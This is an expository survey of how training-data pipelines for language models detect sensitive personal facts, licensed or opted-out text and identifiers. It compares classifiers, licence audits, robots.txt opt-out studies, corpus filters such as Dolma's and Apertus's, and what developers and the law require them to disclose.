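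Two annotators read the 954 texts and confirmed 90% of the labels on average. They agreed on 93% of the texts, and their agreement score was 0.61 after correcting for chance. Most of the wrong labels were on texts that revealed a sensitive fact without giving the person's full name. The annotators had the most trouble with victims of crime, where they confirmed only 69% of labels, because the law is unclear on whether people affected by war, abuse or harassment count as victims of crime.

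These labels are fairly accurate, but the method missed most of the sensitive texts. If 11% of Gemma's 72,262 texts were correct, about 7,900 contained a sensitive fact, and the final 1,216 are about 15% of those. This estimate is rough because it depends on a sample of 100. Even so, the classifiers learned mainly from the disclosures that language models recognise most easily.

For negative examples, Minamoto and colleagues used 8,586 texts that both small models had judged harmless, which made one text in ten in the dataset positive. The true share of positives is far lower, but a classifier trained on realistic proportions would tend to label almost everything harmless.

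### The right topic, but no disclosure

Minamoto and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, takes the least compute and received only weighted counts of 2,000 words. A support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between two groups of points, received each text as an embedding of 100 numbers. ModernBERT, a language model with 310 million parameters, received the text itself.

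The classifiers were first tested by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the dataset is used in turn to test a classifier trained on the rest. ModernBERT scored above 0.95 on every measure, including precision and recall.

They then ran the classifiers on the 1.06 million texts that contained names, leaving out those already in the dataset. Two annotators read 50 texts flagged by each classifier in each of the three categories, and did the same for gpt-oss-120b, which was given instructions but not trained for the task. Where the annotators' averages differed, the table gives both.

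| Classifier | Sensitive fact about a named person | Related topic only | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 22–23% | 65–69% | 9–13% |
| SVM | 31% | 53–55% | 14–16% |
| ModernBERT | 45–47% | 47–51% | 3–6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69–71% | 19–23% | 9–10% |

Under half of the texts ModernBERT flagged contained a sensitive fact about a named person. With 150 texts per classifier, these shares could be off by about eight percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap from 0.95. Nearly all of ModernBERT's false alarms were about the right topic, such as medical care or services for disabled people. Some revealed a sensitive fact about someone they did not name.

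The first two columns add up to between 84% and 96% for every classifier, so all four are good at recognising the topic. They differ much more in how well they distinguish a disclosure from a general discussion. A pipeline that deleted everything ModernBERT flagged would lose about one harmless page for each page with a disclosure. With LightGBM, it would lose more than three, including useful pages about medicine.

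LightGBM has this problem partly because it ignores word order. The two sentences about Tom Reyes and the patient contain the same words the same number of times, so LightGBM must give them the same score. ModernBERT uses word order and can in principle tell them apart. Minamoto and colleagues checked which words influenced LightGBM most. For medical history they found "illness", "hospital" and "cancer", but also "present" and "later", and for disability they found "tournament" and "car". They attribute the irrelevant words to the training labels, which apply to a whole text even though usually only a small part of it is sensitive.

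Even gpt-oss-120b performed poorly in some categories. It was correct on 82% to 84% of the texts it flagged for disability but only 56% to 62% of those it flagged for medical history.

The more accurate classifiers also need far more computing power. Minamoto and colleagues estimate that LightGBM could process the full Japanese corpus of 184 million texts in under a day on eight ordinary processor cores, while ModernBERT would need more than a month on eight graphics chips. These estimates are rough because they had not optimised either model. They ran gpt-oss-120b on eight larger chips and used it only for labelling because it needs so much computing power.

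### What happens when sensitive facts are rare?

Minamoto and colleagues also combined the SVM and LightGBM, flagging a text if either one did. After tuning, the combination had a recall of 0.911 and a precision of 0.845 on the dataset in which one text in ten was positive. In 10,000 such texts, it would find 911 of the 1,000 positive ones. It would flag about 1,078 texts in all (911 ÷ 0.845), so about 167 of the 9,000 harmless texts would be false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 1.9%.

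This rate lets us estimate precision at any prevalence. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the prevalence, then

precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a sensitive fact. In a million texts, the combined classifier would find 911 of the 1,000 sensitive ones and wrongly flag about 18,500 others, for a precision of about 5%. Removing every flagged text would shrink the corpus by only 2%, and quality filters often discard much more. But the false alarms would mostly be pages about illness, crime and disability, so the corpus would lose a much larger share of its text on those subjects.

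The hand-checked shares are higher than 5% mainly because every text in that test contained a name, which makes a sensitive fact more likely. The 7,900 correct texts estimated from Gemma's results are about 0.75% of the 1.06 million. At that prevalence, the formula gives a precision of 27%, close to the 22% to 31% that the annotators found for LightGBM and the SVM separately. For ModernBERT, a precision and recall of 0.95 in cross-validation would give 56%, compared with the 45% to 47% that the annotators found.

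So rarity alone could explain most of the fall. Minamoto and colleagues suggest that cross-validation was also too easy, because both small models had already judged every negative example harmless. This filtering would have removed many of the pages about illness or crime that are easiest to mistake for disclosures.

### Earlier classifiers and what they measured

Earlier studies report high scores on datasets in which sensitive text was even more common. Petrolini, Cagnoni and Mordonini (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Sensitive Data Using Transformer-Based Classifiers*, trained models on 47,539 texts from Reddit. They took their sensitive examples from forums about politics, health, religion and sexuality, including forums for medical students and biologists. On 2,400 test texts, half of them sensitive, their classifier had 97% precision and 93% recall. But these scores measure only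 how well it recognises texts about sensitive topics.

Petrolini and colleagues classify a document as sensitive if it contains both a sensitive topic and personal data, even if the two are unrelated. One of their test sentences says that Joe Biden would not trust a vaccine developed under the Trump administration. Their model labelled it as both health and politics, so a document containing it would count as sensitive for health reasons, though the sentence reveals nothing about Biden's health. They chose this rule to avoid missing disclosures and acknowledge that it is not the most accurate.

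Gambarelli, Gangemi and Tripodi (2022), in *Is Your Model Sensitive?*, tried to distinguish sentences that disclose personal information from sentences that only mention similar topics. Their dataset, SPeDaC, includes 10,675 web sentences in which sensitive and harmless examples use the same phrases. For example, "hey! I'm 33 years old now" is sensitive, but a sentence about lacquer painting being 80 years old is not. The best model classified 98.2% of test sentences correctly. Accuracy fell to 77.6% when the task was to assign sensitive sentences to 61 categories, ranging from criminal charges to a favourite colour.

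The 98.2% probably overstates how well the model would recognise disclosures elsewhere. Gambarelli and colleagues collected sensitive sentences mainly by looking for writers who said "I", and harmless ones partly by looking for reported speech, guesses and jokes, so a model can do well by learning how they chose the sentences. Four linguists who labelled 100 of the sentences matched about 84% to 92% of the original labels (0.68 to 0.84 when corrected for chance), a lower rate than the model's on its test set. The dataset contains no identifiable people, so it does not test whether a model can connect a fact to a named person. The post about Tom Reyes, in which a neighbour describes somebody else, is closer to the dataset's harmless sentences.

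Yavnyi, Sliusarenko and colleagues (2023), in *DeTexD*, defined a different category, delicate text, as text so emotionally charged or potentially upsetting that responding to it could cause harm. It includes toxic text but also, for instance, a calm mention of suicidal thoughts. They selected paragraphs from Common Crawl by website and keyword, and three linguists rated each one. Of the benchmark's 1,023 paragraphs, 340 were rated medium risk or higher. The linguists' agreement was only 0.65 after correcting for chance, so the category is fairly subjective.

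Toxicity detectors missed most delicate text. *Detecting Delicate Text*, a summary by Grammarly, where Yavnyi and colleagues work, reports that Perspective had a precision of 77% and a recall of 29%. A classifier trained on 40,000 delicate and ordinary paragraphs reached 81% and 78%. The toxicity detectors particularly missed text about medicine and mental health, so a developer cannot rely on them to remove information about illnesses from a corpus. A delicate-text classifier would not solve this problem either. It might give a low risk rating to a matter-of-fact statement that a named man has hepatitis, and an angry paragraph about immigrants counts as delicate even if it mentions nobody in particular.

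Newer work uses language models to make or label the training data. *Exploiting Large Language Models to Train Automatic Detectors of Sensitive Data* describes classifiers trained on artificial documents covering six sensitive domains. The best classifier had an F1 of over 90%. Artificial documents avoid the legal problem of collecting real disclosures, but that score does not show how many false alarms the classifier would raise on a crawl. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which examines the notes that ChatGPT keeps about its users, includes a prompt for a language model to find Article 9 data in each note. That task is easier than finding such data in a crawl, because each note is already known to be about a person, while a web page might not be.

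### A cheap filter followed by a stronger model

Minamoto and colleagues propose using a fast classifier to find texts on a sensitive topic, then a stronger model to identify which of them disclose something. At the estimated rates, the combined SVM and LightGBM would flag about 2.5% of texts that contain names. If names are as common in the full corpus as in the sample, the stronger model would process about 1.9 million texts instead of 184 million. At the speed that *Essential-Web v1.0* reports for a 32-billion-parameter model, eight chips could do this in about two days, compared with about six months for the whole corpus. A larger model would take longer, but the proportional saving would be similar.

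The team has not tested this combination, so its accuracy is less clear. To build the dataset, they used a similar sequence of small models followed by gpt-oss-120b, and annotators confirmed 90% of the resulting labels. That is better than the roughly 70% for gpt-oss-120b on the wider collection, but the sequence discarded most of the texts with sensitive facts. A filter meant to catch disclosures would have to pass many more of the difficult texts to the large model.

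The fast classifier would not remove most of gpt-oss-120b's errors either. About 21% of the texts gpt-oss-120b flagged were on a related topic but were not disclosures, and the fast classifier is meant to pass such texts on. Even if it removed every unrelated text and kept every genuine disclosure, precision would rise only from about 70% to 77%. The stronger model therefore needs to get better at connecting facts to people, perhaps through training on the related texts that the earlier classifiers wrongly flagged.

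Each stage also misses some disclosures. If the fast classifier finds 91% of them and the stronger model recognises 90% of those, together they find 82%. Nobody has measured either figure on ordinary web text. Doing so would require people to read a large random sample, because at a prevalence of 0.75%, 1,000 texts would contain only seven or eight disclosures.

Minamoto and colleagues require text to contain a full name before it reaches the fast classifier. They would therefore miss a post that says only that the man at number 14 has hepatitis, although his neighbours would know who he is. They have not tested their classifiers on race, creed or social status, because they found too few examples. They plan to cover more categories and other identifiers, but are cautious about releasing a trained classifier because someone could use it to search a corpus for the facts it was built to remove.

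## Can confidential, licensed or opted-out text be recognised?

A novel on its publisher's website and a pirated copy on a file-sharing site contain the same words, so a pipeline can tell them apart only by records such as the text's source, licence, date or terms of use. How well it can recognise restricted text therefore depends mostly on whether these records exist, are correct and stay attached to every copy.

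Pipelines keep a text's web address more often than any other record, and a developer can use it to look up the site's terms. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) lists the terms of the datasets it used, which vary a lot. The fan-fiction archive AO3 forbids using its stories for commercial generative AI. Amazon controls the licence for a dataset of customer reviews, but the customers keep the copyright in what they wrote. Reddit changed its terms after many researchers had used a public archive of its posts, and the archive is no longer publicly accessible. The posts in an old copy of the archive would not show that the terms had changed.

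### Missing and false licences

A licence should be a better record, because it states what people may do with a text. To check how far developers can rely on licences, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced those of 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Annotators looked for a licence that each dataset's creators had given to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. They then compared the result with the licence shown on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where developers find datasets.

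The sites showed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After the annotators' search, about 31% still had none. Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites made licences look too permissive in 16% to 29% of cases, but this includes datasets for which a site showed no licence at all. Their counts for the 432 datasets that allow only non-commercial or academic use separate the two problems:

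| Site | Shown as open to commercial use | No licence shown | Shown as restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 58 | 374 | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| Papers with Code | 7 | 256 | 169 |

A missing licence is the more common problem on all three sites, but Hugging Face wrongly listed 28% of these datasets as open to commercial use. Mahari and colleagues found that contributors often mistook a licence for code for a licence for data. The 432 also include datasets made with OpenAI's models, whose terms forbid using the output to build competing models. Mahari and colleagues treated those terms as a non-commercial licence, although it is disputed whether the terms bind people who did not generate the data.

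A licence statement can also be false. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes licence laundering, in which somebody redistributes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. A program that only reads licence statements would accept the work. To avoid this in their eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, Kandpal and colleagues judged whole sources instead of individual documents. They excluded a source unless they were confident that the copyright holders had supplied its licence information. This ruled out OpenAlex, a large index of research papers, along with one collection of YouTube transcripts and another of posts from the forum Hacker News.

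They also warn against relying on the licence of a whole collection. FineWeb, for example, has an open licence, but it covers only the collection, and the individual pages are still under their own copyright.

Kandpal and colleagues searched ordinary web pages in 52 Common Crawl snapshots for the markers of three open Creative Commons licences. This gave many false positives, because a page may carry a marker for one photograph while its text is under ordinary copyright. They therefore manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those where all content had a Creative Commons licence. Checking a single domain can classify thousands of pages, but the method excludes openly licensed text from smaller sites.

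The resulting corpus was still large enough to train two 7-billion-parameter models that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of that size. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that some laundered text may remain, that some owners may have changed their licences since late 2024, and that authors who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind.

### Opting out with robots.txt

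Most web pages have no open licence, and the main machine-readable sign of what their owners want is robots.txt, a file in which owners ask crawlers, by name, to stay away from some or all of a site's pages. To keep out OpenAI's training crawler, an owner names GPTBot and disallows every page.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three open training corpora, including C4, using archived copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these corpora came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the crawlers the study tracked. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

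The sites' terms of service were much more restrictive than their robots.txt files, with 45% to 55% of tokens coming from sites whose terms limited how others could use the data. Longpre and colleagues found that the two often contradict each other and that most automatic crawlers ignore the terms. Software can read the terms, but somebody has to decide which clauses count as restrictions. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, searched terms pages in five European countries and estimated that at most 0.092% of sites there refuse text mining or AI training. Even in Longpre and colleagues' random sample, which gives small sites as much weight as large ones, 15.7% had restrictive terms. The countries and dates differ, but much of the gap is probably because Longpre and colleagues also counted general bans on crawling.

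Errors also arise because site owners have to name each crawler they want to block. Among sites that blocked at least one of the organisations Longpre and colleagues tracked, 91.5% blocked OpenAI but only 52.2% blocked Meta, probably because many owners did not know Meta's crawler existed. Some sites (4.5%) blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web" but not ClaudeBot, Anthropic's documented crawler. Anthropic told the researchers that it did not own the first two names. A developer who obeys only the rules that name its own crawler would therefore keep many pages whose owners probably wanted them left out.

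Pipelines could solve this by checking whether a site blocks any AI crawler, but the law may not require them to. EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use. For online content, a machine-readable notice is one way to reserve it. According to Lawenda, a court in Amsterdam found in 2024 that a robots.txt excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough to do so. German courts have disagreed about whether a refusal in plain language counts as machine-readable.

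Opt-outs have continued to spread since 2024. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6% of the top million websites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler in August and September 2025. Lawenda's October 2026 survey of 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany found lower rates, from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The rates are lower because the survey includes millions of little-known sites. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

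Lawenda also matched the files against website platforms' templates to work out who had set each opt-out. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from default settings chosen by platforms and hosting companies. Most of these came from Shoptet, an online-shop platform that appears to have started refusing AI training in its shops' files in August or September 2026. Settings that are on by default were used by 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while those that owners have to switch on were used by at most 2.1%.

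Many Czech shopkeepers have therefore opted out, possibly without knowing it, and a German shopkeeper who has not opted out may never have seen the option. Lawenda notes that it is legally unsettled whether a default counts as the rightholder's decision. Longpre and colleagues do not claim that the absence of restrictions on a site means consent.

A pipeline that starts from Common Crawl already excludes some opted-out text, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it collects pages. Lawenda found that 4.30% of a random sample of Slovak sites had opted out, compared with 2.94% of those in Common Crawl's recent records. The difference comes from sites that block Common Crawl itself. But earlier snapshots may still contain older pages from these sites, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to text from previous years.

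### Preferences about use

With robots.txt, site owners can control who fetches a page but not how it is used. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) proposes a short format for stating which uses they accept. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A site that accepts search engines but refuses model training would publish "train-ai=n, search=y". A program reading this treats each use as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If several statements about the same page conflict, the most restrictive one applies.

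A page with no statement, or a badly formatted one, is classed as "unknown". Writing "Train-AI" with capital letters makes the whole statement unreadable. The draft doesn't specify what developers should do with unknown pages, which would include nearly the whole web at first. It also warns that a reader often can't tell who set a preference, as with the Czech shops.

The standard is not finished. According to its notes, the IETF working group failed to agree on an earlier version and then cut the most disputed terms. Other formats already exist, but few sites use them. Lawenda found opt-out files in TDMRep, a protocol for text and data mining, on at most 173 domains in each of the five countries. IPTC, a news-industry body, recommends thirteen techniques to publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, and a pipeline has to support all of them to catch every opt-out.

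None of these signals forces a developer to comply. *terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system", and *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites a study in which crawlers obeyed stricter directives less often. Martin Thomson, one of the draft's editors, explains in *aipref update* that preferences about use are even harder to enforce. A site owner can catch a crawler fetching a forbidden page, but has no obvious way to tell whether a developer trained on a page the crawler was allowed to fetch.

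Some restrictions depend on who uses the material or when, so they do not fit a yes-or-no answer about training. Indigenous communities can attach Traditional Knowledge labels, from the organisation Local Contexts, to stories, songs, images and records. One label marks material that a community uses only in a certain season. Others mark material that is only for women, only for men, or secret or sacred. Secret or sacred material may be open only to initiated people.

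A museum can label a story in its catalogue as one to be told only in winter and ask visitors to respect that. A pipeline could also read the label if text extraction preserved it, but the restriction would not carry over to a model trained on the story, which may repeat it in July to anyone who asks. The only dependable way to respect the label is to leave the story out of the training data. Even that fails if the same story appears without a label in an old book, because the text itself may not show that anybody restricts it.

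### The Enron emails

Even accurate records don't always show whether a text is suitable for training. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, a US federal regulator investigated it and made its employees' emails public. The collection contains over 600,000 emails from 158 employees. A computer scientist later bought a copy for $10,000 and released it to researchers, who have used it to study how people communicate.

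The emails then became one component of the Pile. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) says the email dataset was originally meant to help investigate Enron's accounting and collapse, and lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX among the models trained on the Pile. Employees wrote the emails privately to colleagues and friends, and the regulator lawfully published them for public scrutiny. A pipeline that checked only the text or only the source would miss one of these facts.

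The Pile's developers compared its components by whether the text is public, whether its use complies with the host's terms of service, and whether its authors consented. *The Pile* (2021) notes that the law typically does not require an author's permission for training, but many people think developers have a moral duty to get it. Researchers also disagree about whether they must follow terms of service, since platforms use these terms to keep independent researchers out while making users agree to private uses of the same data. A developer can therefore break a platform's terms without wronging the authors, or follow the terms without having the authors' consent.

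The Enron emails are public, but the people who wrote them did not intend them for publication or training. The Pile's developers included them. They generally preferred documenting worrying material to eliminating it, because what is appropriate depends on how people use the model. That is reasonable for a corpus that others will adapt, provided they read the documentation. But a table with one row for each component does not distinguish an email about gas prices from one about somebody's divorce.

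### What a model loses without opted-out sites

Developers would have a strong reason to ignore opt-outs if respecting them made models much worse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each from FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. One model used the full corpus. Another was trained without any site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. A third was also trained without 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4%.

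| Training text | Average on ten general tests | Longest exact match with New York Times articles | Questions about facts in those articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% | 23.1 | 28.9% |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8% | 21.3 | 27.5% |
| Without other news sites either | 42.6% | 21.1 | 27.3% |

General knowledge hardly changed. The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, and without it the full model would be ahead by 0.3 points. The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead it. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspapers help a model resist such claims. Reputable news sites also opt out far more often than misinformation sites (60.0% versus 9.1%, in figures Lawenda cites), and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable sites keep their robots.txt files more up to date.

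Excluding opted-out pages most clearly hurt performance in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without opted-out medical pages. Adding those pages raised its score on a biomedical test from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on questions about health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. In the shorter experiment, with only 100 billion tokens of training, the biomedical score fell slightly instead, so the effect may depend on how much training the model has had.

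These results support respecting opt-outs when training a small general-purpose model, but they may not hold for larger ones. The models in the table were all trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison also does not show how much having less text would harm a model, which could matter to a developer who uses all the text available. More sites have also opted out since January 2025.

The experiment also showed that filtering by web address misses copies on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a sequence of 50 tokens with pages from nytimes.com. These made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the filtered one, so the filter removed about a quarter of them. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. The newspaper's copyright still covers these copies, but its opt-out applies only to its own web address. The remaining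 matches probably help to explain why the model trained on the filtered corpus still learned most of the New York Times facts that the model trained on the full corpus did.

### What a text classifier can add

A developer could keep a list of restricted works and use text matching to remove close matches from any site. But a match does not show whose permission is needed. Fan and colleagues examined matches with the science-news site medicalxpress.com and found that the site had republished the text from elsewhere. Removing every match would delete the original publisher's page because a republisher had opted out.

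A classifier can also look for restrictions written in the text, such as "confidential, for the addressee only" or "attorney-client privileged", a lawyer's marking for advice that a court normally can't demand to see. The closest measurements are of plain-language refusals of AI training. Lawenda's rules flagged such statements in robots.txt comments and similar files, and a language model checked 49 of them and confirmed 40. It also confirmed 54 of 59 in terms pages. These are good results, but people write those files and pages to state conditions, so a phrase about permission there is usually meant literally.

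The same phrases would be less reliable on ordinary pages. A law textbook explains attorney-client privilege, and a template for a confidentiality agreement uses the same language without containing anything confidential. Some companies add a confidentiality notice to every email, even routine ones. A notice can also be out of date, since courts and archives publish documents that still carry their old markings. Conversely, a leaked memo may have lost its heading when somebody copied it or when the pipeline extracted the text.

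For text without a notice, a classifier can still estimate whether documents of that kind are usually restricted, as *Olmo 3* did with PDFs. This would catch many bank statements and medical letters, but it can't be perfectly accurate, because identical copies of a text can have different permissions. It also can't detect private agreements. Keller and Thomson point out that a contract permitting a use would probably override a published refusal, so one developer may be free to train on an article that its rivals have to leave out.

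## What do developers remove, and what do they document?

Most published pipelines use the simplest of these methods, searching for strings with a fixed format, such as email addresses. Few look for sensitive facts or confidential documents. Developers generally explain what they removed but rarely report how often the filter was wrong.

### Masking a string or deleting a page

The Allen Institute for AI built *Dolma* (2024), an English corpus of three trillion tokens, for its first Olmo models. The team considered the corpus too large for Presidio, so it used faster but somewhat less accurate pattern rules to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The pipeline replaced each match with a marker if a web page had five or fewer, and deleted the page if it had more. Deleting those pages seems sensible, since Subramani and colleagues found that many of the C4 pages with the most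 matches were phone lists and voter lists.

The Dolma team treated Reddit posts and code more strictly. It deleted any Reddit post with a match, because the posts are short, and any code file in which a separate tool found a password or similar secret.

Masking affected 0.02% of Dolma's web pages, or one in 5,000, and deletion another 0.001%. These shares are surprisingly small, because the counts that Subramani and colleagues made in C4 imply about one real email address for every 40 pages. Either Dolma's pages were far cleaner than C4's, the rules missed most of the addresses, or the percentage measures something narrower than it appears to. The Dolma team, citing Subramani and colleagues, also says that all three kinds of identifier can be found with high precision. But when Subramani and colleagues checked matches by hand, most of the IP addresses that pattern rules had flagged were false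 alarms.

False alarms influence what other developers search for. Penedo and colleagues replaced email addresses and public IP addresses in FineWeb with dummy ones, but left phone numbers in because a pattern rule would have flagged too many other numbers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues masked identifiers in the web text for Apertus, but not in the mathematics and code, where strings of digits and dots often look like identifiers. Code can also contain real email addresses and passwords, so some probably stayed in the training data.

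Some developers did use Presidio. *The German Commons* (2025), which describes 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, combines it with pattern rules to replace email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, card numbers, bank account numbers and web addresses with generic text. The corpus is about a twentieth the size of Dolma. The French company Pleias also used Presidio on Common Corpus, its collection of roughly two trillion tokens, which suggests the Dolma team's objection was more about cost than feasibility.

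For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta instead tried to leave out websites known to contain a lot of personal information about private individuals. Excluding whole sites takes almost no computing power, and it removes the sensitive facts on them along with the identifiers. But it only works for sites the developer already knows about, and Meta did not publish a list of the sites it excluded.

The filter in *Olmo 3* looks for more than any of these. It is meant to remove PDFs that contain identifiers that are sensitive by themselves, such as government identity numbers and login details, or that link medical, employment, educational, biographical or location information to a particular person. Human annotators helped decide which types of document were unsuitable for the public and which details to look for. But the first model reads only the first page, so it would miss a patient's record in the appendix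 of a long report.

The table compares these filters, along with the toxicity filters used for Dolma and Apertus. None of the descriptions gives the filter's precision or recall.

| Pipeline | Method | What it removes or replaces | What the developers say about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma, identifiers | Pattern rules | The string, or the page if it has six or more matches | No rate, but some accuracy given up for speed |
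| Dolma, toxicity | Two fastText classifiers with a fixed threshold | The sentence | No rate |
| FineWeb | Pattern rules | The string | No rate, but phone numbers left in because of false alarms |
| The German Commons | Pattern rules and Presidio | The string | No rate |
| Llama 2 | List of websites | The whole website | No rate |
| Olmo 3, PDFs only | Language models and rules about document types | The whole PDF | No rate |
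| Apertus, identifiers | Pattern rules | The string | No rate, but maths and code left alone because of false alarms |
| Apertus, toxicity | Classifier and ranking | The top-scoring 5% of documents in each language | No rate |

The Olmo 3 filter would probably remove Mrs Solberg's medical letter if it were a PDF. None of the identifier filters for web pages would change the post about Tom Reyes's hepatitis, and Llama 2's rule would exclude the post only if Meta had put the village forum on its list.

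### Why 5% is a ranking

The Apertus toxicity filter involves more judgement than a pattern rule, because somebody had to decide what counts as toxic. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained one classifier for each of nine languages. Most of the training examples came from a public dataset that scores text for racial, sexual, religious and disability bias, and for violence or abuse. Any text with a total score above zero counted as toxic. The team balanced the examples so that half were toxic, ran the classifiers over web pages, and deleted the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

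The last step ranks documents by score within each language, so whether a page stays depends on what else is in that language, not on whether the page itself is acceptable. Suppose the ranking is perfect, and 1% of the pages in one language and 10% in another are toxic. Removing the 5% ranked most toxic in each would delete every toxic page in the first language, but four out of five deleted pages would be harmless. In the second, every deleted page would be toxic, but half of the toxic pages would stay. A real classifier would make further mistakes in both.

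Removing a fixed percentage of text lets the team know in advance how much it will lose, and doesn't require scores to mean the same thing in Polish and Chinese.

But the 5% filter covered only part of the training text. The team did not apply it to FineWeb-Edu, reasoning that the educational classifier had already selected that text strictly. FineWeb-Edu was the main source of English web text in the first stage of training, which lasted for 5 trillion of the larger model's 15 trillion tokens. Apertus was trained on 1,811 languages, and most of them have no toxicity classifier.

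A threshold set on the score instead of a percentage may not reflect a judgement about norms either. For its toxicity filter, the Dolma team trained one classifier to find hateful text and another to find sexual and other unsuitable text, then deleted every sentence that scored above the threshold. A threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9% of the text, and one of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3%. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on tests, but the team chose 0.4 because the lower threshold would have left too little text to reach its target of two to three trillion tokens.

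Both teams explain these choices openly, so anyone can criticise them. A test of whether a norm was broken would have to be applied to each document separately, as the Olmo 3 team does when it asks whether a type of document is meant for the public. Such a test might remove 0.1% of one collection and 30% of another.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

The companies with the most capable models publish much less about their pipelines. They release each major model with a system card or model card that mostly reports tests of what the model can do and how safely it behaves, and usually covers training data in a few sentences.

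OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) mentions filtering to reduce personal information in the training data, and safety classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive content. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 (May 2025) lists deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering. These passages don't define the filtered categories, so a reader can't tell whether "personal information" in OpenAI's card covers a diagnosis or only an email address. They also don't include the amount of text removed or an error rate.

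Anthropic's card contains one rule that depends on how a page is accessed instead of the words on it. The company's crawler does not visit pages that require a password or login. This is a good way to respect the setting a text came from, because a login shows that the site limited its readers, but it doesn't help when somebody has copied the page to an open site.

Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of technical reports showed that companies commonly say little about what they remove. A detailed description could help competitors, and a list of excluded websites would direct people to the personal information on them. Neither reason applies to publishing an error rate for detecting email addresses.

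### What a datasheet asks

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with answers to a standard list of questions, much as electronic components come with a sheet of specifications. Several of the questions correspond closely to normative categories:

- Does the dataset contain confidential data, such as text protected by legal privilege or doctor–patient confidentiality, or people's non-public communications?
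- Can anyone identify individuals from it, directly or in combination with other data?
- Does it contain sensitive data, such as health or financial records, religious beliefs, sexual orientation or criminal history?
- Did the people concerned know about the collection, did they consent, and can they withdraw their consent?

The questions about consent are especially useful because they cover circumstances that scraped text doesn't record. Developers of a small medical dataset could answer them from their own records. For a web corpus, an honest answer to the first three questions is nearly always "yes, probably", which doesn't help anyone find the text concerned.

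The list also includes questions about errors and noise in the dataset and about how its makers cleaned it. Developers could report precision and recall in either answer, but the list has no specific question about them.

Measuring a rule's precision, the share of its matches that are correct, takes little work. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) ran pattern rules for emails, phone numbers and IP addresses on ten pretraining corpora. It sampled 100,000 documents from each corpus, checked up to 100 matches of each type by hand, and multiplied the total number of matches by the precision to estimate how many real identifiers each corpus contained. If 90 of 100 matches are correct, the true precision is probably between 82% and 95%, a range narrow enough to tell a good rule from a bad one.

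Recall takes longer to measure because somebody has to read pages that the rule did not flag. If email addresses are as common as they are in C4, about 4,000 random pages would contain 100 of them. A developer with the budget to train a large model can pay people to read that many pages.

### What the law requires developers to publish

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data on their websites. They must describe the sources, the kinds and approximate number of data points, and the period of collection. They must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they cleaned or modified the data and why.

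For its question about personal information, the law uses the definition in California's consumer privacy act. That definition excludes publicly available information, including information that a company reasonably believes a person lawfully made public. It also excludes information passed on by someone the person told, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. Whether the post about Tom Reyes contains personal information in this sense may therefore depend on what he asked his neighbour to keep quiet, which the developer cannot know.

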